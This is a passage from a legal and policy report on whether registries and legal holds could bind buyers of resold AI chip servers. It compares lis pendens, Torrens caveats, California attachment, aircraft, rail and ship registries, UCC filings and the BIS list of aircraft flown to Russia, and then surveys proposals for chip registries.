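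That answer does not help the agency much, since an injunction against the Owner does not bind an unwitting Buyer A. It is also unclear whether selling used servers is ordinary commerce in this sense. A dealer with 400 H100 servers in a warehouse is selling stock much as a grain merchant does. A data centre company that sells half of its only cluster is making a rarer kind of sale, and servers, unlike grain, have individual serial numbers.

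Some courts went further than *Marcy*. The court in *Griffiths v. Thrasher* (Cetient) thought that most authority favoured applying lis pendens to movable property. A Missouri court called the question unsettled in a dispute over a tugboat (Midpage).

A Kentucky court applied the doctrine to a piano in *P. A. Stark Piano Co. v. Fannin*, which Midpage also reproduces. Fannin had bought the piano while a lawsuit over it was pending. The court explained that the state's 1896 recording law protected only buyers of land. The old rule still applied to other property, so a suit could bind a buyer even if the suit appeared in no register. The Court of Appeals of Kentucky (1962) confirmed that this was still the law.

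Florida's statute covers "real or personal property", which includes servers, but the claimant must record a notice in the county where the property is. This is the closest American match to a lis pendens for chips. However, the statute was written with land in mind, and servers can be moved to another county within a day. The notice also normally expires after a year unless the court extends it.

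The Code of Virginia's *§ 8.01-268. When and how docketed and indexed* limits notices of lis pendens to suits about land, although an earlier subsection mentions personal property. New York also excludes movable property, and the New York Appellate Digest (2022) reports a case in which a claimant could not record a notice against an inn because he claimed only a share in the business. The Philippine Supreme Court also declined to extend lis pendens to movable property, in *MR Holdings, Ltd. vs. Sheriff Carlos P. Bajar* (2012).

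Quebec has gone further than most places. Its Civil Code also allows advance notice of a suit over movable property, if the right at issue can be entered in the province's *Register of personal and movable real rights*. The register opened in 1994 and covers nearly 110 kinds of rights, including a seller's reserved ownership of goods until the buyer has paid. A dealer suing to recover servers sold on those terms could probably file such a notice, but a regulator with only an order against selling probably could not.

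### The caveat

Australia and some other countries use the Torrens system, which registers title to land itself. Buyers become owners when the registrar enters their names. Someone who claims an interest in the land can lodge a caveat, which is a warning on the register. While the caveat is in place, the registrar will generally not register a sale that conflicts with the claim. This protects the claimant more strongly than a lis pendens, which lets the sale go through at the buyer's risk.

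A caveat would suit an agency trying to keep a cluster intact, but it is powerful only because title to land passes by registration. Title to servers passes under the contract of sale, whatever a database shows. If Buyer A pays the Owner and collects 64 servers, a caveat could stop a chip database from recording the sale, but Buyer A would still own the servers. A chip caveat would therefore need a law that made registration a condition of a valid sale.

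### A recorded claim on running equipment

California already has something close to a recorded hold on a working cluster. Attachment is a court procedure that reserves a defendant's property to pay a possible judgment. Under section 488.375 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), the officer does not have to remove an operating business's equipment and instead files a notice with the Secretary of State that names the parties and the court and describes the property. The filing office indexes the notice like a lender's claim, and anyone can request a certificate of the notices against a named person. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *6-19/310.11 Equipment Other Than Vehicle or Vessel* lists a $20 filing fee.

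In California, an attachment lien starts with the levy, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 488.500* (2026), and it generally survives a sale. The main exception, in another section on FindLaw, is for a buyer in the ordinary course of business, roughly a customer of a merchant who sells that kind of goods. The Owner runs a data centre and does not trade in servers, so if its hall were in California and a creditor had attached the cluster, Buyer A would probably take the 64 servers subject to the lien, whether or not it had searched.

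A regulator could rarely use this procedure, because California allows attachment mainly for business debts of a definite amount. The lien also protects the value of the servers but does not stop anyone from dismantling the cluster. Still, a state can publicly record a court's claim to running machines and keep it in force after a sale, without moving the servers.

### What an entry needs in order to bind a buyer

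From these rules one can work out when a registry entry would make an innocent buyer take a server subject to a hold. The argument is built here from existing property law, and nobody seems to have published it as a proposal for AI chips. It has four premises:

1. The hold can follow the machines into a buyer's hands.
2. There is a record where a buyer is expected to look.
3. The entry identifies the machines being sold.
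4. A law gives the entry effect against buyers, whether or not they looked.

A legislature could make a regulator's hold follow a server, even though the regulator does not own the server or have a loan secured on it and only wants the Owner to obey a rule. A creditor who attaches goods does not own them either, but the Code of Virginia's *§ 8.01-557. Lien of attachment; priority of holder in due course* gives that creditor a lien on the debtor's movable property from the moment of levy. The legislature would have to create the regulator's right deliberately, because copying an ordinary injunction into a database does not turn it into a right in the machines.

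A law can strictly do without a registry, since the buyer in the Kentucky piano case could be bound without a record. But under such a law, every honest purchaser of used hardware would bear a risk that even a careful buyer could not avoid. This kind of risk is why so many legislatures required recording for land.

Notice also depends on which records buyers are expected to search. The law firm Reed Smith (2003) describes a problem with companies organised outside California that keep equipment there. Court liens on the equipment are filed in California, while lenders' claims are filed elsewhere, so a buyer who searched only the company's home state would miss the court's lien. Adding a chip registry would make this problem worse unless the law said clearly when buyers had to search it.

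An entry needs to identify the specific servers, because the Owner's name helps only buyers who deal directly with the Owner. Buyer A can find the entry by searching for the Owner's name. Buyer B, who buys from Buyer A, searches for Buyer A's name and finds nothing, because there is no case against Buyer A. The same problem arises after a single sale if a dealer acts as seller of record. A vague description is also inadequate. If the entry covers "half of the Owner's cluster", neither buyer can tell whether that includes the servers on offer.

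A registry entry needs a law behind it to count as notice to a buyer who never saw it. Making the registry well known is not enough. Under the Code's definition, reason to know has to come from facts the buyer knows, and an entry it never saw is not one of them. Still, if most of the trade searched before buying, a court might count a failure to search against a buyer who already had grounds for suspicion.

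Searching a register may not protect a buyer if the law doesn't require owners to register. In the English case *Moorgate Mercantile v Twitchings*, described in *Notes of Cases* (1977), a man bought a car from someone who was still paying for it on hire purchase, so a finance company still owned it. Before buying, he had asked HPI, a private register of such agreements, which had no record of the car. The finance company was a member of HPI, and nobody established why the agreement was missing. The House of Lords ruled for the finance company because it had no legal duty to register the agreement.

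A later case described by Gatehouse Chambers, a set of barristers, went differently. A lender registered its interest in a van, then deleted the entry after receiving a cheque that later bounced. The judge accepted that *Moorgate* did not apply, because this lender had registered its interest and then indicated that it no longer had one. So without a statute, a clean search may protect a buyer only if the claimant did something to mislead the buyer.

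A database that has no legal effect of its own can still be useful as evidence. Its search log might show that Buyer A looked up the 64 serial numbers on day 9 and saw the agency's entry. Buyer A would then have actual notice, which could defeat an innocent-owner defence in a forfeiture case or make continued use of the servers an export offence. The effect of notice depends on the underlying hold, however. If the hold is only a promise by the Owner, a buyer who knows of it usually still gets good title, though the buyer may face a claim for interfering with the contract.

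Such a database also gives some buyers a reason not to search, because a search can only add to what they know. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, but someone has to prove that the buyer did so. A binding entry removes that reason, because the buyer bears the risk of the hold whether or not it searches and can protect itself only by searching.

### The two buyers, with and without an entry

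Suppose now that a statute gives the agency a hold that attaches to all 128 servers on day 5 but does not bind buyers who pay in good faith and without notice. Both sales take place in the United States, and any entry goes on the record on day 5.

| Record of the hold | Buyer A, day 10 | Buyer B, day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Takes free of the hold, unless it knew or should have asked | Takes free if Buyer A did |
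| Serial numbers in a database with no legal effect | Takes free, unless it saw the entry or should have asked | Takes free if Buyer A did |
| The Owner's name in an index that binds buyers | Takes subject to the hold | May take subject to the hold, though a search under Buyer A's name finds nothing |
| Serial numbers in a registry that binds buyers | Takes subject to the hold | Takes subject to the hold, and a search would have shown it |

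The name index produces a harsh result for Buyer B, who had no realistic way to find the entry. A legislature could protect such buyers, but then the Owner could remove the hold from its servers by selling them through an intermediary.

The date of the entry matters as much as its form. Suppose Buyer A buys 64 servers free of the hold before the agency makes a binding entry by serial number on day 15. Buyer A can pass on its clean title, so Buyer B, buying on day 20, also takes the servers free of the hold, even if Buyer B has read the entry. Lawyers call this the shelter rule, and without it an innocent buyer could own servers that nobody would buy. Under this rule, an entry made five days late is useless against the first buyer and usually against later ones too.

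Buyer B's position also depends on where the servers are when it buys them, because courts generally apply the law of that place to decide who owns goods. If Buyer A sells the 32 servers while they are still in Ohio, American law governs the sale and a binding entry made on day 5 counts. If Buyer A ships them abroad first and sells them from a warehouse there, the local law may give Buyer B clean title, whatever an American registry contains.

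## Registries for aircraft, ships, railway stock and loan collateral

Several registries already bind people who buy expensive movable property. A buyer of an airliner can search for claims by serial number, and in some countries the same record can show a court's seizure. In 2022 BIS published a list of individual aircraft that nobody may service without permission. AI chips have no registry of this kind. But American lenders file public notices about their borrowers' property, and one such notice may well cover the cluster in the example.

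### Aircraft

The *Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment*, a 2001 treaty usually called the Cape Town Convention, provides for international registries of claims on movable equipment. The aircraft registry opened in 2006 and is run by a company in Dublin. It records the interests of lenders, lessors, and sellers who keep ownership until the buyer has paid. Under a protocol to the treaty, it also records sales. It covers airframes, helicopters and engines above certain sizes. Each engine has its own entries, separate from those of the aircraft carrying it.

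Users of the aircraft registry, formally the International Registry of Mobile Assets, identify an object by its manufacturer, model and serial number. Anyone may search the registry. A lender needs the borrower's written consent to register an interest, but the registrar has no duty to check that the consent was real. A paper published by UNIDROIT, the intergovernmental institute behind the treaty, calls this a notice registry and compares it to registers of loan collateral. An entry gives notice that someone claims an interest but does not prove that the claim is valid.

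Such a system is quick, but it lets wrong entries in. Whoever made a wrong entry must remove it when the owner demands this in writing. If they refuse, a court can order them to, but only courts in Ireland, where the registrar is based, can give orders to the registrar. An American judge who wanted an entry removed would have to rely on the creditor to obey or on an Irish court to order the removal.

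Priority depends on when an entry became searchable. If one bank lends against an aircraft on Monday and registers on Friday, and a second bank lends on Wednesday and registers on Thursday, the second bank ranks first, even if it knew about the Monday loan.

A buyer who registers its purchase takes the aircraft subject to interests registered earlier, but free of interests that could have been registered and were not, even if the buyer knew about them. In American sales law, by contrast, the buyer's knowledge matters. If servers came under the aircraft rule, an agency that emailed Buyer A on day 8 but made no entry in the registry would not have affected Buyer A's title.

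Some countries let courts and tax authorities use the registry too. Article 40 of the Convention allows a country to declare that certain "non-consensual" rights, which arise without the owner's agreement, can be registered and rank like a lender's interest. UNIDROIT's *Declarations deposited under the Cape Town Convention* lists 45 countries that have done so. Most of their declarations, including China's and India's, cover the rights of a creditor who has obtained a court order attaching an aircraft to satisfy a judgment, and many also cover unpaid taxes.

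A regulator's hold usually comes before any judgment, and only a few declarations cover measures taken that early. Sweden's and Iceland's include provisional seizures, and Lithuania's includes any right under which an aircraft is under arrest or detention. Latvia's seems the closest to covering a regulator's hold. It includes a prohibition noted in the national aircraft register by decision of a "court or institution", which suggests that an official body could obtain one without suing.

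The United States did not make an Article 40 declaration. Under the *Declarations Lodged by the Government of the United States of America*, non-consensual rights that rank ahead of a lender in American law keep that rank without registration. A search of the International Registry can therefore miss some claims on an American aircraft.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also keeps a national register of aircraft ownership. In *Philko Aviation v. Shacket* (1983), a dealer sold a new plane to the Shackets, who paid, took it away and left the paperwork to him. He then sold the same plane to Philko, which had checked the FAA's records and found them clear. The Supreme Court held that an unrecorded sale could not defeat an innocent third party, so the Shackets stood to lose the plane unless Philko had actually known of their purchase. A similar law for servers would protect later buyers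 who searched the register over earlier buyers who paid, collected the machines and forgot to file.

### Railway vehicles

Railway vehicles came under the same treaty much later, through the Luxembourg Rail Protocol. The Protocol took effect on 8 March 2024, according to *The Luxembourg Rail Protocol to the Cape Town Convention* by the Rail Working Group, an industry association that promotes the Protocol. Gabon, Luxembourg, Paraguay, South Africa, Spain, Sweden and the European Union have ratified it. The public can search its registry online at any time.

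The Protocol's drafters could not use existing serial numbers. Rail Working Group's *The URVIS number under the Luxembourg Rail Protocol* (2025) explains that manufacturers may duplicate or recycle serial numbers, and that the running number painted on a vehicle can change when it moves to another network. The registry therefore issues a new number, called URVIS, which has 15 random digits and a check digit and is never reused. Each number costs €15. A creditor who wants to register an interest must make sure that the vehicle permanently carries the number, on a plate of about 15 by 10 centimetres on each side of the vehicle.

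At that price, numbers would cost €1,920 for the 128 servers in the example, or €15,360 for all 1,024 accelerators, which is little compared with the value of the cluster. It would be harder to attach the numbers so that nobody could move them from one server to another. Prosecutors say stickers were moved this way in the Super Micro case.

The rail Protocol covers only whole vehicles. A component can have its own URVIS number, but a creditor cannot register a separate interest in it, as they can for an engine on the aircraft registry. A law on chips would have to settle whether an entry for a server still covers its accelerators after they are removed.

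Under the Convention, a buyer of a railway vehicle takes it subject to interests already on the register and free of unregistered ones. Buyers can also file a notice of their purchase, which the Rail Working Group recommends as a defence against fraud. Under the Protocol, however, these notices are purely informational and do not decide who owns the vehicle. Owners and creditors now also have United Nations rules for linking URVIS numbers to digital platforms that can track a vehicle's location in real time, though the tracking is optional (Rail Working Group, *UN Model Rules updated to include digital platforms*, 2026).

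### Ships

Countries have kept national ship registers for centuries. A register typically records each ship's owner and mortgages, and anyone can request a copy of the entries. In the United States, a sale or mortgage of a ship registered with the Coast Guard binds third parties only if it has been filed or they actually know of it. A ship can change its name, flag and owner within a week, but it keeps the same seven-digit International Maritime Organization (IMO) number until it is scrapped. Large ships must have this number permanently marked on the hull.

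A claimant who wants to hold a ship usually asks a court to arrest it. A court officer serves the warrant on the ship itself, which may not leave until the owner provides security for the claim or the court sells it. Arrest is the nearest maritime equivalent to seizing servers in their racks. However, owners normally get their ships back quickly by providing a guarantee, which suits a creditor but would be of little use to an agency that wanted to keep a particular cluster intact.

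English courts can protect claimants even when a ship is sold before it is arrested. In *The Monica S* (1967), cargo owners started a claim against a ship, and its owner sold it before they served the papers. The judge let the claim against the ship continue even though it had a new owner.

Maritime law also allows some unrecorded claims to bind innocent buyers, including crews' claims for wages and collision victims' claims for damage. In *The Bold Buccleugh* (1851), a steamship sank another vessel and was then sold to a buyer who knew nothing of the accident. The court still allowed the victims to enforce their claim against the ship. Ship buyers manage this risk by demanding promises from sellers and holding back part of the price. The law lets these claims bind buyers because a ship can sail away from the people it has harmed, and servers pose roughly the same difficulty.

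A British court's power under the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 comes closer to a recorded hold. At the request of any "interested person", the court can forbid any dealing with a registered ship for a set time. A sale of such a ship is not complete until the registrar enters it, so an order to the registrar can stop the sale. The order works much like a caveat on land. It is less clear whether a regulator with no claim of its own would count as an interested person.

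### The list of aircraft flown to Russia

BIS came close to putting an enforcement notice on individual machines on 18 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had just banned flying many aircraft into Russia without a licence, including foreign-built ones with more than 25% controlled American content. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Identifies Aircraft Exported to Russia In Apparent Violation* (2022) named aircraft flown to Russia in apparent violation of this rule. Anyone anywhere who refuelled them, repaired them or supplied parts for them without permission risked breaching General Prohibition Ten, which bans dealing with an item after a known violation.

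The first Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of aircraft in potential violation of US export controls had 100 aircraft, identified by operator, tail number, serial number and type (JD Supra, *Russia Ukraine Update as of March 21*, 2022). Later that month, BIS added 73 aircraft and removed 12 that it had authorised to return to owners in partner countries, leaving 161 (Descartes, *Commerce Department Updates List Of Aircraft Exported To Russia In Apparent Violation*). In August it added the first foreign-built planes, 25 of them (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Adds First Foreign-Produced Planes to Restricted Aircraft List*, 2022). The version of 12 September 2025 contains 306 aircraft, 57 of them Aeroflot's (BIS, *Current BIS List of Commercial and Private Aircraft in potential violation*, 2025).

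The serial numbers soon proved necessary, because a plane's tail number changes when its owner registers it in another country. In one early update, BIS changed the listed tail numbers of 32 aircraft that had apparently moved to the Russian register, Airport Technology reported. The list now shows both current and previous tail numbers. One Nordwind Airlines Boeing 737, for example, has gone from VP-BDW to RA-73313, but its serial number is still 35700.

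*BIS Signals Aggressive Enforcement Approach to Russia Related EAR Violations* (International Trade Insights, 2022) points out that General Prohibition Ten applies to an item involved in a violation whether or not BIS has announced it, so the restriction does not depend on the list. The list makes it harder for a mechanic or a buyer to deny knowing about the violation. But BIS published the list on its website, and the statute that can make publication count as notice applies to documents in the Federal Register. BIS might therefore still have to show that a particular buyer had seen the entry or had other reasons for suspicion.

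The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) overstated the effect in 2022 when it said the lack of service would "effectively" ground the planes' international flights. Its *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges*, issued against Nordwind in December 2025, records ten flights that October by three 737s on the list, five of them between Russia and Tajikistan or Kyrgyzstan.

Some evidence suggests that the planes had fewer places to go. Earlier Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) orders against Nordwind cited flights from Turkey and Egypt in 2022 and from Iran in 2023, but recent ones mention only Central Asia. The cargo airline Aviastar-TU had flown from China in 2022 and 2024 and from Mumbai in August 2024. BIS's *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges* (2026), issued against Aviastar in March, cites 14 recent flights, all inside Russia. This pattern would be consistent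 with foreign airports and repair firms having begun to refuse the planes. But BIS chooses flights that show violations and does not publish the airlines' full schedules. Both airlines were also under denial orders, so the list's effect cannot be separated from the effect of those orders.

An aircraft can also come off the list for political reasons. In September 2025 BIS removed eight planes belonging to Belavia, the Belarusian national airline. *США отменили ранее введенные против Беларуси санкции в области авиации*, an article on the Latvian news site Jauns.lv, links the easing of restrictions on Belavia to talks in which Belarus released 52 prisoners. A buyer or lender pricing the risk of an entry would have found the removal hard to predict.

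### Lenders' filings and GPUs

In the United States a public record may already mention the Owner's servers. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code governs loans secured on movable property. A lender protects its security interest by filing a short form called a financing statement, usually with a central office in the borrower's state of incorporation. The form must name the borrower and the lender and indicate the collateral, for which the words "all assets" are enough. The borrower authorises the filing by signing the security agreement. The filing normally lasts five years, and the lender can renew it.

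Filing offices index these statements by the borrower's name. Lenders do not have to list serial numbers, and a buyer cannot search for them. A filing is generally ineffective if a standard search under the borrower's correct legal name would miss it. Anyone can obtain the Owner's filings, but the description "all assets" does not show whether the Owner has 128 servers or 12, or which ones.

In August 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave announced a $2.3 billion loan facility, led by Magnetar Capital and Blackstone, with its Nvidia chips as collateral. CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus gives the interest rate as about 9.6 percentage points above a benchmark. The borrower was a subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. II, which pledged substantially all its assets. A second subsidiary borrowed up to $7.6 billion in 2024. Someone buying servers from the CoreWeave group would need to know which company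 owned them, because a search under the parent's name could miss filings against the subsidiary.

Lenders do not seem to rely heavily on the machines as collateral. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) describes lenders who rely mainly on customers' contracts and see security over the hardware as "belt and braces". Chips lose value quickly, and a long contract with a good customer may be worth more than the servers used to fulfil it. Such a lender registers its security interest because filing is cheap, but may pay little attention to where each server goes.

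If the Owner sells pledged servers, the lender's interest generally follows them, so Buyer A would take its 64 servers subject to that interest unless the lender had agreed to release them. The lender would also have a claim on the money Buyer A paid. A careful buyer therefore searches under the seller's name and asks the lender for a release before paying. Without any new law, an agency could tell the lender about the case on day 0, and a worried lender may then refuse the release.

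The main exception, as with California's attachment liens, is for a buyer in the ordinary course of business, who takes goods free of a security interest that the selling merchant created, even if the buyer knows about it. The exception does not help Buyer A, because the Owner is not a dealer, and it may not help Buyer B either. If Buyer A is a dealer and Buyer B is an ordinary customer, Buyer B still takes the 32 servers subject to the lender's interest, because the Owner created that interest, not Buyer A.

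Buyer B would find nothing by searching under Buyer A's name. If Buyer A is located in the same state as the Owner, the old filing remains effective for the servers without any change of name. If Buyer A is located in another state, the lender generally has a year to file there under Buyer A's name. The name index already has the gap that would cause problems for an agency's hold, and American lenders and buyers have tolerated it for decades.

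Australia deals with this gap for some property. Its national register of security interests lets people search for cars, boats and aircraft by serial number. If a serial-number search just before a sale would not have shown a security interest, the buyer usually takes the property free of that interest. Computer servers are not in these categories. Adding them would be a modest change to the register, though it would cover lenders' interests and not regulators' holds.

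American law has a precedent for government notices in a name index. When a company fails to pay federal tax, the government gets a lien on all its property. The lien does not bind a later buyer or lender until the tax authority files a notice, usually in a state office under the taxpayer's name. After that, it can bind someone who buys business equipment without searching the index, although the law protects ordinary retail customers. A tax lien differs from a hold because it secures a debt and does not forbid a sale, but it shows that Congress can make an agency's notice bind buyers of movable property.

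### The lender against the agency

Suppose the Owner's lender filed its financing statement six months before day 0, and the agency obtains its hold on day 5. Their order of priority depends on whether the hold gives the agency a right in the servers.

| The agency's measure on day 5 | Result against the earlier lender |
|---|---|
| Injunction against the Owner | No ranking, because the agency has no right in the servers |
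| Attachment or similar court lien | The lender ranks first |
| Forfeiture | The lender can keep its interest if it proves that it is an innocent owner |
| New hold under a statute that does not mention priority | Probably the lender |
| New hold under a statute that puts it ahead of earlier loans | The agency |

The forfeiture statute expressly counts the holder of a recorded security interest as an "owner", so the lender's filing also helps it there.

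When the agency is collecting a fine, its rank determines how much money it recovers. Suppose the servers would sell for $20 million, the Owner owes the lender $15 million, and the agency has a lien for an $8 million fine. The lender takes its $15 million, and the agency gets the remaining $5 million. If the lender had already committed to lend another $4 million and pays it out on day 60, this advance normally ranks ahead of the agency too, leaving the agency with $1 million. Such advances are realistic, since CoreWeave's loan facilities let the borrower draw the money in stages.

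Losing priority is more serious if the agency wants to keep the cluster together. After a default, the lender may repossess the servers, without a court order if it can do so peacefully, and sell them. The sale ends any lien that ranks below the lender's, so if a later hold worked like a lien, buyers would take the 128 servers free of it. The lender would not have to sell them all to one buyer.

The enforcement case could itself cause a default, since some loan agreements treat a borrower's legal violations as defaults. An agency might therefore cause the break-up it wanted to prevent. To avoid this, it would need an order that also bound the lender, or a statute that delayed repossession while a hold was in force. Lenders would object to either, and they would charge more for loans if a regulator could later take priority over them.

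### How far the comparison holds

The difference in price between chips and aircraft matters more for a registry than the difference in number. An airliner can cost tens of millions of dollars, so its buyer will pay for lawyers to search several registers and for an inspection of the plane. A dealer with a small lot of used servers will want a search that takes a few minutes. The difference in number is more obvious. The BIS list had 306 aircraft three and a half years after it began, and one cluster of the size in the example contains more than three times as many accelerators. But car registries already handle many millions of objects, and software can file a thousand serial numbers as easily as ten.

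Aircraft are also much easier to watch than servers, because nobody outside a data centre can see a server change hands. BIS used public flight tracking to find the flights listed in its orders.

Aircraft need permission to fly, which gives creditors and governments a second way to stop them. The FAA's page *The Cape Town Treaty* describes an authorisation that lets a lender have an aircraft struck off the national register and exported. An H100 needs electricity, cooling and a network connection, but no official approval to run. The nearest substitute for that approval is the cooperation of the building's operator, who can refuse to power the servers or open the doors.

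Withdrawing permission to fly does not always ground an aircraft. Many of the planes on the BIS list used to be on Bermuda's register, and in March 2022 Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of the planes in Russia. Russia put them on its own register and they kept flying. A hold on chips would face the same problem wherever the local government did not want to enforce it.

The aircraft and railway registries also depend on creditors, who pay for entries because registration gives them priority. Owners would get no such benefit from an agency's hold, and many would prefer that their chips were not listed. Lenders might want a serial-number index for GPUs, because it would protect them after a resale. But if they rely mainly on customer contracts, as Clifford Chance describes, they have less reason to pay for an index than aircraft lenders had.

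## Proposals and laws for recording who holds AI chips

People who have proposed recording AI chips mostly wanted to catch smugglers or verify treaties, so they designed the records for inspectors rather than buyers. The earliest designs date from 2023. In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to giving the Commerce Department power to keep its own record.

### The first proposals

Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed a directory of chip owners in 2023 so that inspectors could check whether anyone was breaking agreed limits on training large AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that chips would periodically save snapshots of the model they were training, and inspectors would analyse logs from a sample of chips. To draw a fair sample, the inspectors would have to know which chips existed and who had them.

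In October 2023, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald published a more detailed design for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* argues that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. It proposes that BIS keep a central registry of exported AI chips and their owners. Exporters would supply data under a licence that BIS would normally grant, and owners would have to report reselling, destroying or losing a chip.

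Under Fist and Grunewald's proposal, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would pick chips at random every two weeks and require their owners to submit them for inspection, for example by posting them to a US commercial office abroad. Staff would check each chip's identity, look for tampering and return it within a day or two. If an owner failed to produce a chip, BIS could investigate the owner and any previous owners, inspect the owner's premises or issue a temporary denial order. Fist and Grunewald estimate that a pilot would cost under $1 million and the full programme about $11 million a year.

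The number of inspections follows from a standard sampling formula. If N chips out of a stock of S have gone missing, one random pick finds a missing chip with probability N/S. The chance that n picks all fail to find one is (1 − N/S)ⁿ. To find at least one with probability p, BIS therefore needs this many inspections:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If a million chips are abroad and 10,000 of them are missing, the formula gives about 229 inspections for 90% confidence. BIS would need about 460 a year to have the same confidence in every six-month period.

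This would work for detecting smuggling on the scale of a large cluster, but not a single sale. Suppose the Owner's hall were abroad and the Owner sold 64 servers, containing 512 accelerators, on day 10 without telling BIS. At 500 inspections a year, each fortnightly draw would pick about 19 chips out of a million. Each draw would have about a 1% chance of including any of the 512, and a full year of draws would have about a 23% chance. CNAS also suggests exempting small purchases, such as those of eight chips or fewer. An H100 server contains eight, so an owner could stay within such an exemption by selling servers one at a time to different buyers.

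The registry would be more useful if the Owner reported the sale honestly. BIS could then write to Buyer A on day 11, nine days before the resale to Buyer B. If the case concerned an export violation involving these servers, General Prohibition Ten would restrict Buyer A from then on, but for most other holds the letter would come too late.

A separate CNAS suggestion comes closer to stopping a sale in advance. BIS could license large exports on condition that the end-user agrees by contract to get any necessary BIS licence before reselling the chips. BIS would then hear about some sales before they happened. But like the voluntary holds described earlier, the agreement would bind only the end-user who made it.

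Forum reports in 2023 and 2024 discussed chip registration in general and a register run by a non-profit organisation. In February 2024, Girish Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. The registry was meant to show how much computing power each country and company had.

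### A duty to report changes of ownership

By 2025 there was much more evidence of smuggling. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. They recommended that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip.

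Recording changes of ownership would matter for holds because export rules mostly apply when goods cross a border or when their use or user changes. If the Owner's hall were in Frankfurt and Buyer A bought 64 servers and left them running for the same customer, an ordinary export rule might not apply, but a duty to report new owners would still cover the sale.

The duty would depend on companies reporting truthfully, since BIS could check few of the reports itself. According to Grunewald and Fist, BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so, and criminal penalties require a wilful violation. A seller who deliberately left a sale unreported and claimed to have forgotten might therefore face little risk of a penalty.

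### Registries for international agreements

Other proposals assume that governments have agreed to limit AI development and want to check on each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes a chip registry among its methods. Chip owners and data centre operators would register their chips with a central regulator, stating who owns them and where they are. Someone would have to update the entry after a sale. Scher and Thiergart rate the registry as highly feasible and think it would take less than a year. They propose no penalty for failing to register, because their report does not cover enforcement.

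Scher and Thiergart expect the first round of registration to be the hardest, because millions of AI chips already exist and, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. Governments would have to rely on owners to declare their chips, and inspectors would check the declarations by counting a random sample of the declared chips. To find undeclared chips, governments would have to rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. New chips would be easier to register because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

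For this purpose, a chip's location matters more than its owner. Scher and Thiergart want AI chips concentrated in a few closely monitored data centres, though companies and individuals could still own them. Selling servers without moving them would matter little to a treaty inspector but a great deal to the agency in the example.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes two records as part of a "pause button" for dangerous AI training. One is a supply registry, in which chipmakers would register their factories with an international body and report how many chips they make, to what specifications, and to whom they sell them. Inspectors would compare the reports with factory output and customs documents. Companies that misreported could lose export privileges or access to markets, or pay large fines.

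A supply registry would show the first sale of a server but probably not a resale. The chipmaker knows that it sold 1,024 accelerators to the Owner or to a server manufacturer, but it has no particular reason to know that the Owner later sold half of them.

The other record, a "chain of custody", would follow each chip after that first sale. A chip would get a cryptographic identifier at the factory, and a central database would log its owners, transfers, location and declared use. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a new international body keep the database, though they accept that it might have no authority over sovereign states. National customs officers would seize undeclared or blacklisted chips, and companies that broke the rules could lose access to firmware updates, cloud services or even electricity. Certified auditors would visit data centres, and software would look for anomalies,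 such as a chip that belongs to one laboratory but reports activity from another region.

This scheme comes closest to marking a chip as the subject of an enforcement case. The international body could issue "reputational or technical flags" to guide national regulators and suppliers. But Al Ramiah and colleagues do not say whether a prospective buyer could see a flag or whether it would affect the buyer's title. If a supplier refused to update a flagged server, an innocent Buyer B would have a less useful machine but would still own it.

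Al Ramiah and colleagues call the chain of custody feasible when combined with audits and automated monitoring, but give no timetable. They acknowledge that factories make millions of AI chips a year and the chips are easy to move. They took most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, so the two proposals are not independent evidence that a registry would work.

Ansari assesses chip registries but does not design one. His survey rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms for AI governance on a four-point scale, using the more cautious rating where his sources disagreed. He rates registries as "near-term", meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research, and customs data analysis as already possible. Customs data can show suspicious flows of chips between countries, but not which company bought 64 particular servers.

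Ansari argues that a registry is easier to enforce for chips than for many goods because so few factories make advanced ones. This is a good argument for a chip's first entry, but not for resales. By the time the Owner sells to Buyer A, the factory is no longer involved, and the registry depends on data centre companies and dealers. The published ratings also concern how hard it is to build and run a record. A legislature would still have to decide how an entry affects a buyer's rights, which could take much longer than a year.

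### A reporting order for large clusters

The United States has already tried to record large clusters on its own territory. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari sees the order as evidence that governments can administer this kind of reporting, though nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to cheat.

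The order applied to clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had networking above 100 gigabits a second. For eight-bit arithmetic, that is roughly 50,000 H100s. The cluster in the example has about a fiftieth as many, so the Owner would not have had to report it. As under the remote-access rule, a company just above the threshold could have dropped below it by selling some servers to a buyer who moved them elsewhere. A record of individual chips avoids this weakness because each chip keeps its entry however the owner divides the cluster.

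### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the *Chip Security Act*, a bill to require location verification on exported AI chips. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, keep a record of each chip's location and current end-user, and require companies with export licences to supply this information.

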